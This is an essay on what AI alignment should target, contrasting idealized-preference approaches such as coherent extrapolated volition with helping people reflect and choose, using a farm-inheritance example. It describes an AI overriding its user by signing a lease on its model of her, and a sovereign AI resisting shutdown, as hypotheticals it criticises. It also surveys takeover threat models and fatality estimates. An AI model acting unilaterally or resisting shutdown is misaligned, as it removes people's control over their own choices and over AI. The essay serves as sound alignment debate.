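# Empowering people to reflect and choose, instead of modelling their idealized preferences

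## What is the alternative to acting on people's idealized preferences?

The alternative to acting on a person's idealized preferences is to improve her actual conditions, by giving her information, time, resources and options, and then leave the choice to her. Both approaches are ways to help someone on her own terms when she may not know what those terms are. She may want something only because of a mistake, want two incompatible things, or have no view yet. Philosophers have often responded by asking what she would want with full information and a clear head. A helper who acts on idealized preferences works out what she would choose under those conditions and brings it about.

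Parents, doctors and governments have long faced this choice. It now arises for AI because researchers are trying to build systems that could do either on a very large scale. People who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the right ends, often say that the target should be "human preferences". In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Michael T. Dale and Bradford Saad point out that this term is flexible and that writers often leave its meaning intuitive, so some of the agreement is only verbal. They also doubt that this is the right target, because human preferences include those of sadists.

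### An AI that cares a little

The question is starkest if people build an AI far more capable than themselves, lose control of it, and find that it mostly wants things that have nothing to do with them. Ryan Greenblatt guesses in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) that keeping people alive would probably delay the AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, losing it well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. A very slight concern for people might therefore decide whether they live.

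Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, argued over how likely AI systems are to care about the preferences of weaker agents in the comments under Soares's 2023 post *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. Christiano thought it quite plausible, because humans spend a little on what weaker creatures want, humans are the only minds of this kind that anyone has observed, and AI systems learn by imitating them. Soares doubted it, because "caring about the preferences of weak agents" can take a huge number of forms and he expected the form an AI ended up with to do people no good. Christiano still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about half.

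The disagreement continued after that thread. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, argued in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) that a superintelligence wouldn't necessarily spare Earth's sunlight just because it is a tiny share of the Sun's output. He compared asking for it to asking Bernard Arnault for $77.18 of his $170 billion, which Arnault would refuse. This is a fair answer to anyone who relies only on how small the sacrifice is. But Christiano's argument also relied on the AI caring a little about humans, and the comparison is less relevant to a billionaire who cares a little about the person asking.

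Greenblatt estimates a perhaps 85% chance that an AI that takes over would have at least some small motivation to keep humans alive, and around a 25% chance that humans would go extinct after a takeover. The 85% includes motivation from kindness and from the possibility that other powerful parties, such as aliens, would pay the AI to spare people. A commenter on his notes put the same chance at no more than 10 to 15%, with only about 1% for care that comes from training. Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, and neither person's estimates are based on measurements.

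The part of this dispute that has developed most is how training on human material affects an AI's motives. In a December 2025 talk, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic and was speaking for himself, noted that evolution shaped animals that had no concept of genetic fitness to care about, whereas an AI trained on a vast amount of human writing already has human notions of good and bad available as possible motives. In the discussion under his *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, Steven Byrnes argued that this human influence would not last. He said that an AI that keeps inventing new fields for centuries without human input must keep changing itself, and needs some objective to tell its good ideas from its bad ones. In his view, that objective replaces the AI's niceness as the changes accumulate. Another participant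 thought a good character would more likely than not survive, but was more nervous about superintelligence. In *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (2026), Soares still held that if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI with anything like current techniques, the most likely outcome is that everyone dies.

### What care leaves open

Even if Christiano is right and the AI does care a little, it still has to decide how to act on that care. Yudkowsky and Soares list ways this could go wrong in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An AI that cared about "free people getting what they want" might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might separate people and give each a limited supply of wishes, which all but the most careful would use to ruin their own lives. It might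 hold everyone to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. Or it might let people grow and change, but steer them toward its own odd tastes. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not forecasts, and they expect that things will never get this far.

Christiano responded to a version of this worry in 2023. He said that when ordinary people try to help a creature and see that it hates the help, they try something else. He added that respecting someone's preferences usually involves ideas like autonomy and self-determination, and that an AI could avoid killing people without working out their "extrapolated volition", meaning what they would want if they knew more and had thought further. Soares replied that he had a different failure in mind, in which creatures whose preferences are not very consistent endorse every step along a path but end up somewhere they would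 have rejected at the start. He gave the example of teenagers with bad philosophies who might commit to them permanently if given the power.

Both seem to be right about the failure they describe. Asking people is enough to learn that they don't want to be killed, and an AI that cared at all about the answer would stop there. Asking doesn't prevent drift, because people would agree to each step. Someone else in the thread wondered why a helper worried about drift wouldn't just leave the creatures alone. That would avoid one kind of harm, but a helper who could cure a disease and holds back for fear of changing what the patient later wants is not obviously kind.

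The problem arises even in counting survivors. Greenblatt counts someone as dead if the AI has altered her, without her informed consent, into a person with wildly different wants. He does not count someone as dead if the AI has scanned her and now runs her as software, as long as she agreed to this or would be fine with it on reflection. So whether she counts as dead can depend on what she would think after reflection she has never done.

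### A woman inherits a farm

The options are easier to see in a smaller case. A woman inherits a farm from her uncle. She has lived in a city for twenty years and knows the farm mostly from summer visits. She doesn't know whether to sell it, work it or do something she hasn't thought of. An AI with ample resources wants what is good for her.

The AI could do what she asks now. On the evening after the funeral she says she wants to get rid of the place, and by morning the AI has sold it to the neighbour. This has some merit because it respects what she said, but she said it on a bad evening, before she had seen the accounts or heard that a tenant would rent the fields and leave her the house.

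An AI helping a woman decide what to do with her farm could do what a fully informed version of her would want. It has information on the soil, the debts and the land market, and enough about her to model what she would think if she were well rested and had taken all of that in. It predicts that she would lease out the fields and keep the house, so it signs the lease. If the model is accurate, she gets an arrangement that suits her. But she learns by letter of a decision she didn't make, and philosophers disagree about which improved version of a person should decide.

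Or it could help her decide. It pays the tax bill so she doesn't have to sell in a hurry. It commissions a soil survey, explains the debts, introduces her to two farmers nearby, and offers to pay for a year away from her job. It tells her about tenancies and trusts that take over land for conservation. Then it waits for her to decide, and after a year she may still sell to the neighbour, for less than he first offered.

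The AI may know just as much about her in the last case as in the one before it. It may have the same model of her better-informed self, and may tell her what the model predicts if she wants to hear it. But it does not sign anything based on the model, and she can dismiss the prediction and do the opposite.

Whether the AI should hold back like this depends on questions people disagree about. Holding back is slow, and the AI has to stand by while she makes what it believes is a mistake. This will seem a strange way to be kind to someone who thinks what matters is that she ends up with the life that suits her best. But she may care about making the decision herself, however it turns out. The AI's model of her may also be wrong in ways that only she would notice. And there may not yet be any fact about what she would want. If she comes to care about the farm only by spending a winter on it,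 then what she "would want" depends on which winter the AI imagines for her.

A *preference* is a person's favouring one outcome over another, as she is now, whether or not she has said so. Her *idealized preferences* are what she would want under improved conditions, such as full information and clear reasoning. Somebody has to specify which improvements count and how she reaches them, and each specification is an *idealization procedure*. "She reads the soil survey and sleeps on it" is one, and "she farms for ten years without money worries" is another, and they could easily give different answers about the lease. In a footnote to their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI might aim at what people would be trying to do if they were wiser, knew more and were more who they wished to be. Somebody would have to define each of those three conditions before a machine could use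 it.

In the *process-based approach*, the AI helps people work out and pursue their own ends instead of acting on a model of what they would conclude. Carlsmith argued for something close to this at the scale of a whole civilization. He would have people build safe AI systems that help them become wiser and more competent, and continue doing so after superintelligence arrives. He contrasted this with an older picture in alignment, in which people build a "sovereign" AI with exactly the right values. He pointed out that such an AI would still take over the world and prevent anyone from shutting it down, even if it did perfect things afterwards. His reasons are mainly about danger, since an all-powerful ruler is a gamble even with good values, while the reasons in the farm case are mainly about whose life it is. Other researchers have tried to turn the idea into a quantity that a machine could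 maximize, roughly how much a person's actions can still affect the future.

On this approach, the AI's *supply* is the information, time, resources and options it gives people, together with the order in which they arrive and the way it presents them. For the woman with the farm, the supply includes the survey, the year's income, and the fact that she met the two farmers before she saw the accounts. *Steering* is the influence of the supplier's choices on what a person ends up wanting or choosing, whether or not that influence is deliberate. If the AI introduces her to two farmers who love their work but not to a third it knows went bankrupt, it has steered her a little, even if it picked those two because they lived closest.

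### Two questions

The process-based approach may still require choosing an idealization, although much of its appeal is that the actual woman does the reflecting and nobody has to say which improved version of her counts. The AI still has to decide how long she should have, which facts are worth her attention, and whether "sell it", said on the night of the funeral, is a decision or a symptom of grief. If a persuasive cousin moves in for the winter and keeps urging her to sell, the AI has to decide whether that is part of her reflection or interferes with it. Each answer appears to rest on some view of what conditions are good for choosing, which is what an idealization procedure specifies. A defender can reply that a rough view, which she can question and overrule as she goes, requires much less of the AI than a complete specification that it applies once on her behalf.

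An AI that helps someone reflect may still determine her decision through its choice of what to show her. Suppose it can predict that she will sell her farm if she goes through the accounts first, but keep it if she first spends a week there in May. One has to come first, and whichever the AI arranges, she decides freely and for reasons she can give, but the AI knew the outcome in advance. It could toss a coin or ask her where she would like to start, though she would then be choosing from a list it drew up. Human advisers also steer people, but they predict less accurately, and a client who distrusts her lawyer can find another. In the scenario that Christiano and Soares were arguing about, the AI holds nearly all the power, its care for her is slight and mixed with everything else it wants, and she may have nobody else to ask.

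## Why is it hard to say which idealized self should count?

The AI that signs the lease for the woman with the farm has to model some improved version of her, and somebody has to decide which one. Philosophers were working on this question long before it came up for AI. Many of them think that what is good for a person depends on what she wants, but not on everything she happens to want. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, David Sobel (2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. He also supposes that he has no desire for pineapple but would love it if he tried it. Marrying the sweetheart would do the woman no good, and Sobel would benefit from eating pineapple even though he doesn't want it, so it seems natural to look at what each of them would want with better information.

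### The fully informed adviser

In *Facts and Values* (1986), Peter Railton used this thought to define a person's good as whatever an improved version of that person would want the actual person to want or pursue. The improved version is "fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances" and makes no errors of reasoning, including errors about the means to his ends. Philosophers call the informed version of a person an ideal adviser. In such accounts, as Kurt Norlin (1995) describes them, the adviser has to grasp the ways the person's life might go imaginatively as well as intellectually.

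Railton's adviser considers what she would want for the actual person, rather than for herself. A version of the woman who knew everything about the farm would not need a soil survey, but she would want the actual woman, who lacks that knowledge, to get one.

Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), started from the desires themselves. As Loeb (1995) explains, Brandt counted a desire as rational only if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", meaning as much criticism and correction from facts and logic as possible. On the night of the funeral, the woman wants to be rid of the farm. If she wants this because she believes the farm loses money, and the wish fades when she goes over accounts that show otherwise, Brandt would not count it. If it survives everything she learns, he would count it, even if the neighbours find it odd. The rational thing for her to do is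 whatever she would do with the surviving desires and full information, and Brandt thought this captured everything that is clear in the phrase "the best thing to do".

Murphy (1999) points out that these similar-sounding definitions describe different hypothetical situations. Only Railton asks what the informed person would want his actual self to want. Railton also requires full information, while Brandt requires only established facts. Suppose the valley will be much drier in twenty years, but no scientist has established this yet. Railton's adviser would know it and might tell the woman to sell, while Brandt's procedure would leave her wish to farm unchanged.

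### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) applies the same idea to an AI that might reshape the world. In its opening example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. In a sense Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this his *volition*. The step from what Fred asks for to what he wants is short enough here to go unnoticed. Yudkowsky proposed that the first powerful AI should take a much longer step of the same kind for all of humankind, and act on the result.

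The AI would work out what people would want if they were improved in four ways. They would know more, as Fred would if he could see into the boxes. They would think faster, which for Yudkowsky includes thinking better. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks would find the easy way that he would otherwise have needed another week to think of. They would be more the people they wished they were. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred is never a reason to kill and hopes to outgrow it, his extrapolated wishes would not include killing Steve. They would also have grown up further together, because people form their views in the company of others.

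Yudkowsky then adds that the AI should act where the extrapolated people converge and their wishes support one another. It should consider only the desires that a person would want it to consider. It may rewrite its own procedure, or replace itself with something else, if the extrapolated people would want that.

Yudkowsky also names three things that can go wrong. *Spread* is unpredictability in what a person would come to want. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as with someone who would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. When the distance is large, she finds the result "blankly incomprehensible". As these three grow, the AI should do less, and it should lose confidence in "do this" much sooner than in "don't". Suppose there were an 80% chance that people's remote future selves would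 put a huge value on cheesecake for reasons nobody can now grasp. Yudkowsky thought this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

He wanted the AI to leave options open and wait where humankind's course depends on decisions it hasn't yet made. He thought that people would probably want emergency first aid from it, and would want to decide their futures themselves. This brings his proposal closer to the process-based approach than its name suggests. But the AI uses its extrapolation to tell which questions are still open, so people get to decide only those questions on which it can't predict that they would agree.

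Yudkowsky favoured a stricter rule between friends. He thought a person helping a friend should stop extrapolating when the friend would no longer readily agree, because people extrapolate badly and are too fond of running other people's lives for their own good. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept that. Yudkowsky thought a superintelligence calls for different precautions, since one that explained to Fred why his wish was dangerous and then granted it anyway would hardly be helping him.

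The wording of the conditions has changed over the years. In the short summary that opens Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later explanatory web page, people know everything the AI knows, think as fast as it does, know themselves perfectly and have better self-control or more ability to modify themselves. The list leaves out growing up together. Better self-control also isn't obviously the same as being more the person one wished to be, since somebody might wish to be less controlled. The list is meant only as a rough statement, but a machine would need an exact one, and the two versions could lead to different results.

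### Knowing what every life is like

Each of these accounts needs somebody, real or modelled, who knows what the possible lives would be like. Connie Rosati (1995) describes this as a bird's-eye perspective, which is supposed to take a person beyond her own limited one. She argued that no single person could occupy it. Sobel argued the same in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) and concluded that the approach was unworkable.

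Sobel gives the example of an adviser who has to find out which of many possible first kisses would be best. After the first few, she can no longer find out what the next one would be like for someone who has never kissed anybody. The same problem arises with whole lives. Someone who grew up in the farm's valley and never seriously considered leaving would have a kind of contentment there that consists partly in not comparing it with anything. An adviser who has just sampled forty other lives can't experience that contentment.

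A defender might let the adviser forget each life before she starts the next, then give back all her memories at the end. But she would then suddenly remember forty lives, which would make her unlike any of the people who lived them. Her verdict would also depend on how patient or easily bored she is, which somebody has to settle in advance. Alternatively, the adviser could read accurate reports of the lives without living them. But then she would understand another person's pride in a field of barley only as far as her own experience allowed, and the idealization was supposed to remove that limitation.

 

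More modest uses of the idea survive this objection. The woman is choosing between only three or four lives, and an adviser who knew those fairly well would be worth hearing even if she had missed something about each. The objection is more serious for anyone who says the adviser's verdict *makes* an outcome good for the woman, because that view requires a verdict and a definite adviser to give it.

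Rosati also doubted that the informed self has any authority over the actual one. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu explains Rosati's argument that these accounts identify a person with her current motives, though she may have ideals that conflict with them. If the woman is timid, her informed self might recommend a safe tenancy because it suits a timid person, and she could fairly answer that she is trying to stop being timid. Beaulieu defended the accounts by counting a person's ideals among her motives, which helps, but somebody then has to decide how much the woman's ideal weighs against her timidity.

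### Why improve the person at all?

David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) asks what reason there could be to consult an improved version of a person at all. He compares this to checking a watch's battery, an analogy Sobel reports in his 2009 paper. Someone who wants to know the time has reason to check the battery, because the watch may not show the correct time. But if the time were simply whatever his watch showed, a flat battery couldn't make the watch wrong, and he would have no reason to replace the battery.

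Something similar holds for wanting. If things are good whether or not anyone wants them, then rest and information help a person see which ones are good. Railton and Brandt can't give this reason for idealizing, because on their view a thing is good for a person *because* some version of her would want it, so that version has no independent answer to get right. Enoch thought that such philosophers have a natural reason to rely on a person's actual desires, and that they turn to idealized ones only because the actual ones give unacceptable answers. He called this ad hoc, but made an exception for philosophers who admit that they are revising the ordinary idea of value rather than describing it. Sobel notes that Railton and Brandt had offered their accounts in that spirit, so the objection has much less force against them.

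Sobel replies that the informed person can be right or wrong about what the options are like, which is an ordinary fact and not a fact about value. He compares this to a careful test of which ice cream somebody likes best. The testers clean her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time and vary the order, so that the taste of toothpaste doesn't spoil whichever flavour comes first. They can see that these steps improve the test without knowing her favourite in advance. Also, a desire that rests on a false picture of something is, in a sense, not a desire for that thing. For example, the woman wants to marry her sweetheart, but the marriage she wants isn't available.

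Enoch was not persuaded, and answered with *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Sobel's reply does seem to give a good reason for supplying information and vivid experience, but much less reason for the other improvements people usually add. *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith 2021) lists eight cases that make idealizing attractive, and only one of them is a plain mistake about the facts. In that case, a man wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a robot that feels nothing. In another, a woman enjoys the thought of a colleague's suffering and wishes she didn't. She may have an accurate idea of the suffering, so to leave that desire out, somebody has to rank her wish to be kinder above her wish to see him suffer.

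Sobel's defence also depends on the point he attacked in 1994. He acknowledges that an idealization loses this justification if it can't give an accurate forecast of the options. In 2009 he still thought informed-desire accounts were the most plausible available, but he did not claim to have answered the worry about first kisses.

### What could pick out the right procedure

Carlsmith asks what separates an idealization procedure from a blow to the head or brainwashing, which also change what people want. He imagines a robot with "maximize paperclips" written in a slot in its design. Engineers could make this robot far cleverer and check that the contents of the slot stayed the same. They also wouldn't need to idealize it, because they could read its values from the slot. Carlsmith assumes that people have no such slot, only a tangle of beliefs, habits and feelings, so there is nothing to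 hold fixed while the procedure runs.

A self with full information would have nothing left to learn from the world, and Carlsmith feels the attraction of letting that self count, but it would be very unlike a human. He describes a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing off tiny machines and can't explain why in terms that the present Carlsmith would understand. When Carlsmith is drawn to a world of happy puppies instead, this being tells him that it would be a terrible mistake. He can't tell whether his enlarged self has discovered something precious or gone wrong. Full information also wouldn't settle conflicts between things that a person wants for their own sake. If the woman wants to carry on her uncle's work and also to live near her friends, she can know everything about both and still have to decide.

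Letting her choose the procedure herself may not solve the problem, because she may be as torn about how to decide as she is about the farm. And if her present opinion about method settles everything else, that opinion can't be wrong, yet people do come to doubt their methods. Someone who trusts lists of pros and cons may reasonably start to doubt them when her list favors leaving her husband.

Asking which procedure a person would choose if she were idealized is circular. It would also justify far too many procedures, since someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips would presumably approve of the brainwashing. Carlsmith also can't find a particular point at which to stop idealizing. If ten copies of him thought about each step for a thousand years, he would wonder why it wasn't a hundred copies.

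Yudkowsky recognized this circularity and proposed a way to start. The AI can ask how a person would define wisdom if she knew more and thought faster, then ask the resulting wiser self to define it again, while tracking how far she has moved from the original person. By contrast, nobody can ask how she would define a made-up word like "flongy" if she were flongier. Yudkowsky's method has the advantage of starting from the person as she is, but different starting rules could still lead to different results, and he didn't claim otherwise. If there were several endpoints, each best by its own standard, he was prepared to accept any of them as long as people ended up somewhere nice to live.

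### The same two years in a different order

The example of the woman and the farm shows how two sensible procedures can disagree. In both, the AI models two years of her life in as much detail as it likes. In one year she works the farm without money worries, and in the other she stays in the city and takes a promotion that puts her in charge of a dozen people. The procedures differ only in which year comes first. At the end of each, the AI asks the modelled woman, who remembers both years, what she wants the actual woman to do.

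Suppose the farm comes first. She arrives knowing almost nobody and has little to compare the work with except a job that bored her. The winter is hard, but by spring she can tell from the gate which ewe is in trouble, and she is used to seeing what she has done by the end of each day. Then she takes the promotion. She is good at it, but meetings now seem a strange way to spend a morning, and at weekends she reads about drainage. This idealized self wants the actual woman to keep the farm and work it.

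Now suppose the promotion comes first. She finds that she likes running things, and by the end of the year several people depend on her. When she moves to the farm, she misses them. She learns just as much about sheep, but the winter feels like time away from her life, and she mostly notices that the farm is a small business that does badly in a wet year. She wants the actual woman to sell it.

The farmer and the manager can both describe the two years accurately, and each can explain why she thinks the other is mistaken. The farmer thinks the manager got attached to an office before she had found out what work could be like. The manager thinks the farmer fell for the first thing that wasn't her old job. If the AI asks them which order is better, each will choose her own.

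This case is invented, and many people would make the same decision in either order. But Carlsmith expects order to matter somewhat even among fully informed selves, because it often matters in ordinary life. For example, someone meets a woman who loves the Stoics, moves to another state with her, reads Seneca, and ends up with new friends and new convictions.

Sobel's ice-cream testers taste the flavours in different orders, which works because the taste of the last flavour fades, but the effects of living through a year of somebody's life don't. The AI could run both orders a thousand times with small variations, and might find that 600 of the modelled women keep the farm. It would then know how often each result occurs among the variations it chose to run, and it's hard to see why that would be a reason for the actual woman to become a farmer.

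### How much agreement is enough

Defenders of idealization can accept most of this and still think that the approach works, because a vague standard can have clear cases, just as some people are clearly bald although "bald" is a vague word. The farmer and the manager agree that they don't want to lose the farm over an unpaid tax bill before thinking about it, and that they don't want the neighbour to get it for half its value. An AI that acted only on these points would be justified, and Yudkowsky's rule that it should listen for "no" more readily than it says "yes" seems right for such a case. Carlsmith similarly concedes that his possible idealized selves may disagree about a great deal, but he doubts that many of them want to spend their lives eating bricks.

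When the selves disagree, a defender of idealization can say that the two lives are not comparable for her, so neither choice would be a mistake. This is reasonable in the case of the farm. But it means that her idealized preferences don't settle the choice she needed help with, and if the AI signs a lease anyway, it is no longer acting on what she would want.

Another option is to bet that careful procedures for idealizing a person's values mostly lead to the same place. If they do, she gains by following one of them, and if they don't, she loses nothing, because no answer was better than another. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay objected that this holds only for people who don't yet know what they value. Someone who is already sure that she wants to farm could lose something she cares about by deferring to a procedure whose result is partly an accident of its design. The objection seems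 right, and it makes the case for idealizing weakest for people with the firmest views.

Carlsmith ends up treating idealized selves as advisers whom a person may consult and overrule. When a friend was upset that his idealized self might be a villain like Voldemort, Carlsmith answered that the friend could reject that self and the procedure that produced it. On Carlsmith's view, what someone would want under certain conditions is one more fact for her to respond to, and by responding she partly makes herself a person with certain values. He admits that he hasn't worked this out, in particular how such a choice can avoid being arbitrary when there is no standard for it to meet. If he is right, though, an AI that computes her decision and carries it out removes part of what would have made the decision hers.

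These difficulties favour a rival approach only if it handles them better. A helper who refuses to go beyond what people ask for will still hand Fred an empty box. The order of the woman's years also remains a problem, because she will live through them in only one order, while the AI can model both and see where each leads. Unlike the modelled women, she can change course as she goes. She can leave in February, ask for the promotion again, or decide that she doesn't trust how fond she has become of the place. How much that is worth depends on who arranged the years, and on whether she has the time, money and knowledge to change course.

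## What would people need in order to reflect and choose for themselves?

The woman needs money to leave the farm in February, and she needs to know that leaving is possible. Political philosophers have long asked what a society owes to citizens who disagree about how to live, so they have thought a lot about what people need for choices like this. Several answered that society should supply the means and let people choose their own ends.

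### Means and ends

John Rawls gave the best-known answer in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He listed *primary goods*, things a person has reason to want whatever else she wants, which are rights and liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect. The last are roughly the public conditions that let people think their own plans are worth pursuing. A government that shares these goods out fairly doesn't have to know who wants to farm and who wants to write music. Rawls would give the woman secure title to her land, the freedom to take any job, a fair chance of getting one, and a fair income, and let her decide how to use them.

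Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, objected that the same goods do much more for some people than for others. In Ingrid Robeyns's summary of his criticism, a disabled person needs more resources than an able-bodied one, and different kinds. If the woman had a bad back, the income that let her uncle work the fields would only let her pay somebody else to work them.

Sen therefore looked at what people can do with their goods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) defines *capabilities* as the things people can do and be if they choose, such as being well nourished, getting married or travelling. A capability that someone has realized is a *functioning*. Whether money would enable the woman to farm depends on her back, whether the other farmers will lend a newcomer a baler, and whether the lower field floods. An AI that followed Rawls might send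 her a cheque, while one that followed Sen would ask what she could do with the money and perhaps send a hydraulic lift as well.

Sen also thought we shouldn't judge how people are doing by how satisfied they are. Robeyns reports his view that nobody should accept a theory on which a contented slave or an oppressed housewife is leading a good life. A generous AI that took contentment as a sign that people had enough would give the least to those who had learned to expect little.

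The philosopher Martha Nussbaum took the approach in another direction by listing central capabilities that everyone should have. One is practical reason, the ability to form one's own idea of a good life and think critically about how to plan for it. Others include health, friendship and play. An AI working from her list would notice if the woman had become so isolated in the valley that she had nobody to think with, even if she had plenty of money. Sen deliberately left his own theory open. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach*, he thought evaluations of how people are doing should be as open-minded as possible, which some critics saw as a failure to finish the theory.

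Their disagreement shows how hard it is to give people means without having any view about ends. If the lift and a holiday cost the same, somebody has to judge that being able to work the land matters more to her than a fortnight at the sea. Christopher Lowry argues in *Beyond Equality of What* that liberal theory can't adequately answer Sen's criticism while staying neutral about the good life in the conventional way, and he defends public debate about what makes a life go well. I think this is a smaller problem for an AI that helps one person, because it can ask her, than for an AI that decides what to give a million people.

 

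Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, take Sen's approach as the starting point for a machine's objective. They note that a list of fundamental capabilities is difficult to compile, and try to avoid needing one by considering any goal a person might have.

### Information, time, resources and options

Information can correct the woman's mistakes about the farm, but it won't settle a conflict between two things she wants for their own sake. Even accurate information may not help her. She may not be able to follow a four-hundred-page drainage report until she has tried to drain a field. She may give too much weight to the land's exact market value because it is a number, and too little to how lonely she would be in January. She also can't unlearn what she has read, so if the AI shows her a letter in which her uncle hoped she would stay, she can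 no longer decide without thinking about it.

Her grief can ease with time, and she can learn some things only by being there for a while. But while she thinks, the neighbour may withdraw his offer, the roof may leak, and the tenant may find another farm. A year of reflection won't be worth much unless the AI keeps her options open, perhaps by paying the tenant to wait.

How she uses the time also depends on who she spends it with. A commenter on *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from Stuart* suggested that people's moral views depend heavily on their surroundings and the status games they play, and that some of those games make people want to protect their views from further reflection. The woman might befriend neighbours who think that selling land is a betrayal, and by October she might refuse to discuss a sale again. A helper who accepted her refusal might be accepting the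 neighbours' decision, but insisting that she keep an open mind would overrule what she had clearly decided.

Money lets her decide without the tax bill forcing her choice, but it can also push her in one direction if it comes with conditions. A year's income that stops when she sells is partly a payment for not selling, so the AI would do better to give her the same sum whatever she does. Even then, she may hesitate to do something she thinks the AI would dislike if she expects to need its help again next year. If the AI gives the same help to everyone in the valley who inherits land, fewer farms will come up for sale, and a young couple who hoped to buy one will have to go elsewhere.

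An extra option may leave her worse off, even though she is free to ignore it. Suppose the AI promises to buy the farm at full value whenever she likes. Her brother wants her to sell and lend him the money, and before the offer she could truthfully tell him that nobody would pay a fair price. Now she has to justify keeping the farm every time the family has dinner. Cases like this are one reason philosophers have found it hard to rank sets of options by size. An option may also be no use to her in practice, such as a conservation trust that takes over land but has a six-year waiting list.

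### Time for a whole civilization

Toby Ord and William MacAskill, two philosophers who helped found the effective altruism movement, proposed something similar for humanity. In their *long reflection*, people would first make themselves reasonably safe from extinction and other permanent disasters. They would then spend a long time working out what is valuable before doing anything as large and hard to reverse as settling space. Ord (2020) suggested centuries or more. Hilary Greaves and colleagues (2019) suggested perhaps tens of thousands of years, Wei Dai (2019) thousands or millions, and MacAskill, in a 2018 interview, perhaps a million.

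These figures differ by a factor of thousands, and it isn't clear what evidence could narrow the range. Carlsmith has similar trouble finding a point at which to stop idealizing, though real people can decide as they go that they have thought for long enough. The woman waits a year and then makes the choice herself, whereas almost everyone who lived during a reflection of ten thousand years would be thinking on behalf of their descendants and would die before anyone chose.

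The economist Robin Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, objected that many small choices by many people normally add up, within decades, to changes that are too hard to undo. To prevent this for thousands of years, a world government would need a great deal of control over people, which it might not give up at the end. Someone who favours the long reflection can answer that it would rule out only a few actions, such as launching ships to other stars, and so would need much less policing. But small changes could still pile up, and the people who finally chose might have drifted a long way without ever deciding to. Part of the disagreement is about values, since Hanson seems to care less than Ord and MacAskill about whether the distant future is good by the standards of people alive now.

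MacAskill has since moved toward a proposal that doesn't depend on a pause. He is now at Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world could get through the arrival of superintelligent AI. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, he asked what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like, and said that he, a moral philosopher, had "no clue". In January 2026 he proposed aiming for *viatopia*, a state in which society is on track for a very good future, whatever that future turns out to be. In viatopia, the risk of catastrophe would be very low, many moral outlooks could flourish, many futures would still be open, and people would make the major decisions through careful reflection.

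He explained the reasoning to Rob Wiblin in an interview recorded that February. People don't know enough about the best possible future to aim directly at it, and if they lock in their best guesses now, they may lock in errors they can't yet see. He also argued that it would be safer for a coalition of democracies to build superintelligence than for any single actor to do so. This matters for reflection because whoever controls the most powerful AI during a period of reflection can end it.

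Viatopia is less exposed to Hanson's objection, since a society can keep changing while it stays in a good position. But somebody still has to judge which positions are good. MacAskill's description of viatopia includes both reflection and the flourishing of many moral outlooks, and these aims can conflict. For example, a religious community that teaches its children that it is wrong to question the faith adds to the variety of outlooks, but it also keeps some people from reflecting. Anyone trying to bring about viatopia would have to decide how much of one aim to give up for the other. That decision is much rougher than a full idealization procedure, and people could revisit it, but it depends on a similar view of what good reflection is.

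### Real and simulated reflection

Reflection takes a long time, and AI could speed up only part of it. Stefan Torges's *How long is the long reflection?* (Forethought, 2026) has the subtitle "AI can speed up learning, but it cannot speed up becoming." An AI tutor might teach the woman in a week what her uncle learned about drainage in ten years, but it couldn't make her someone who has spent ten years on a farm, although it could model such a person.

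Paul Christiano proposed a goal for AI that depends on modelling of this kind. It is an example of *indirect normativity*, Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI its values indirectly, for instance by referring to what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions (EA Forum, *Indirect normativity*). Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition is another example, but in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) wanted a definition precise enough to be mathematics. His definition starts with a function that describes how one particular person's brain responds to what the person perceives. The person is then imagined in a hypothetical environment with vast computing power and as much time as they need. The AI's goal is whatever goal the person eventually settles on.

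The designers can leave the moral philosophy to someone who has no deadline, which Christiano thought worthwhile when the designers might be facing a catastrophe. He claimed only that this was, to his knowledge, the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He didn't think it was an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

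This is formally a process, because the definition contains no list of good things and leaves everything to a person's own thinking. In use, however, it is an idealization, because no actual person does the thinking. The computation is far too large to run, so the AI has to estimate the result and act on that. If the AI helped the woman in this way, she would still learn about the lease by letter. As part of the idealization, the designers also have to choose the hypothetical environment, including whether the person is alone there, what she can look up, and whether she can talk to copies of herself. In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano himself described the worth of a world as his judgement of it "after an idealized process of reflection".

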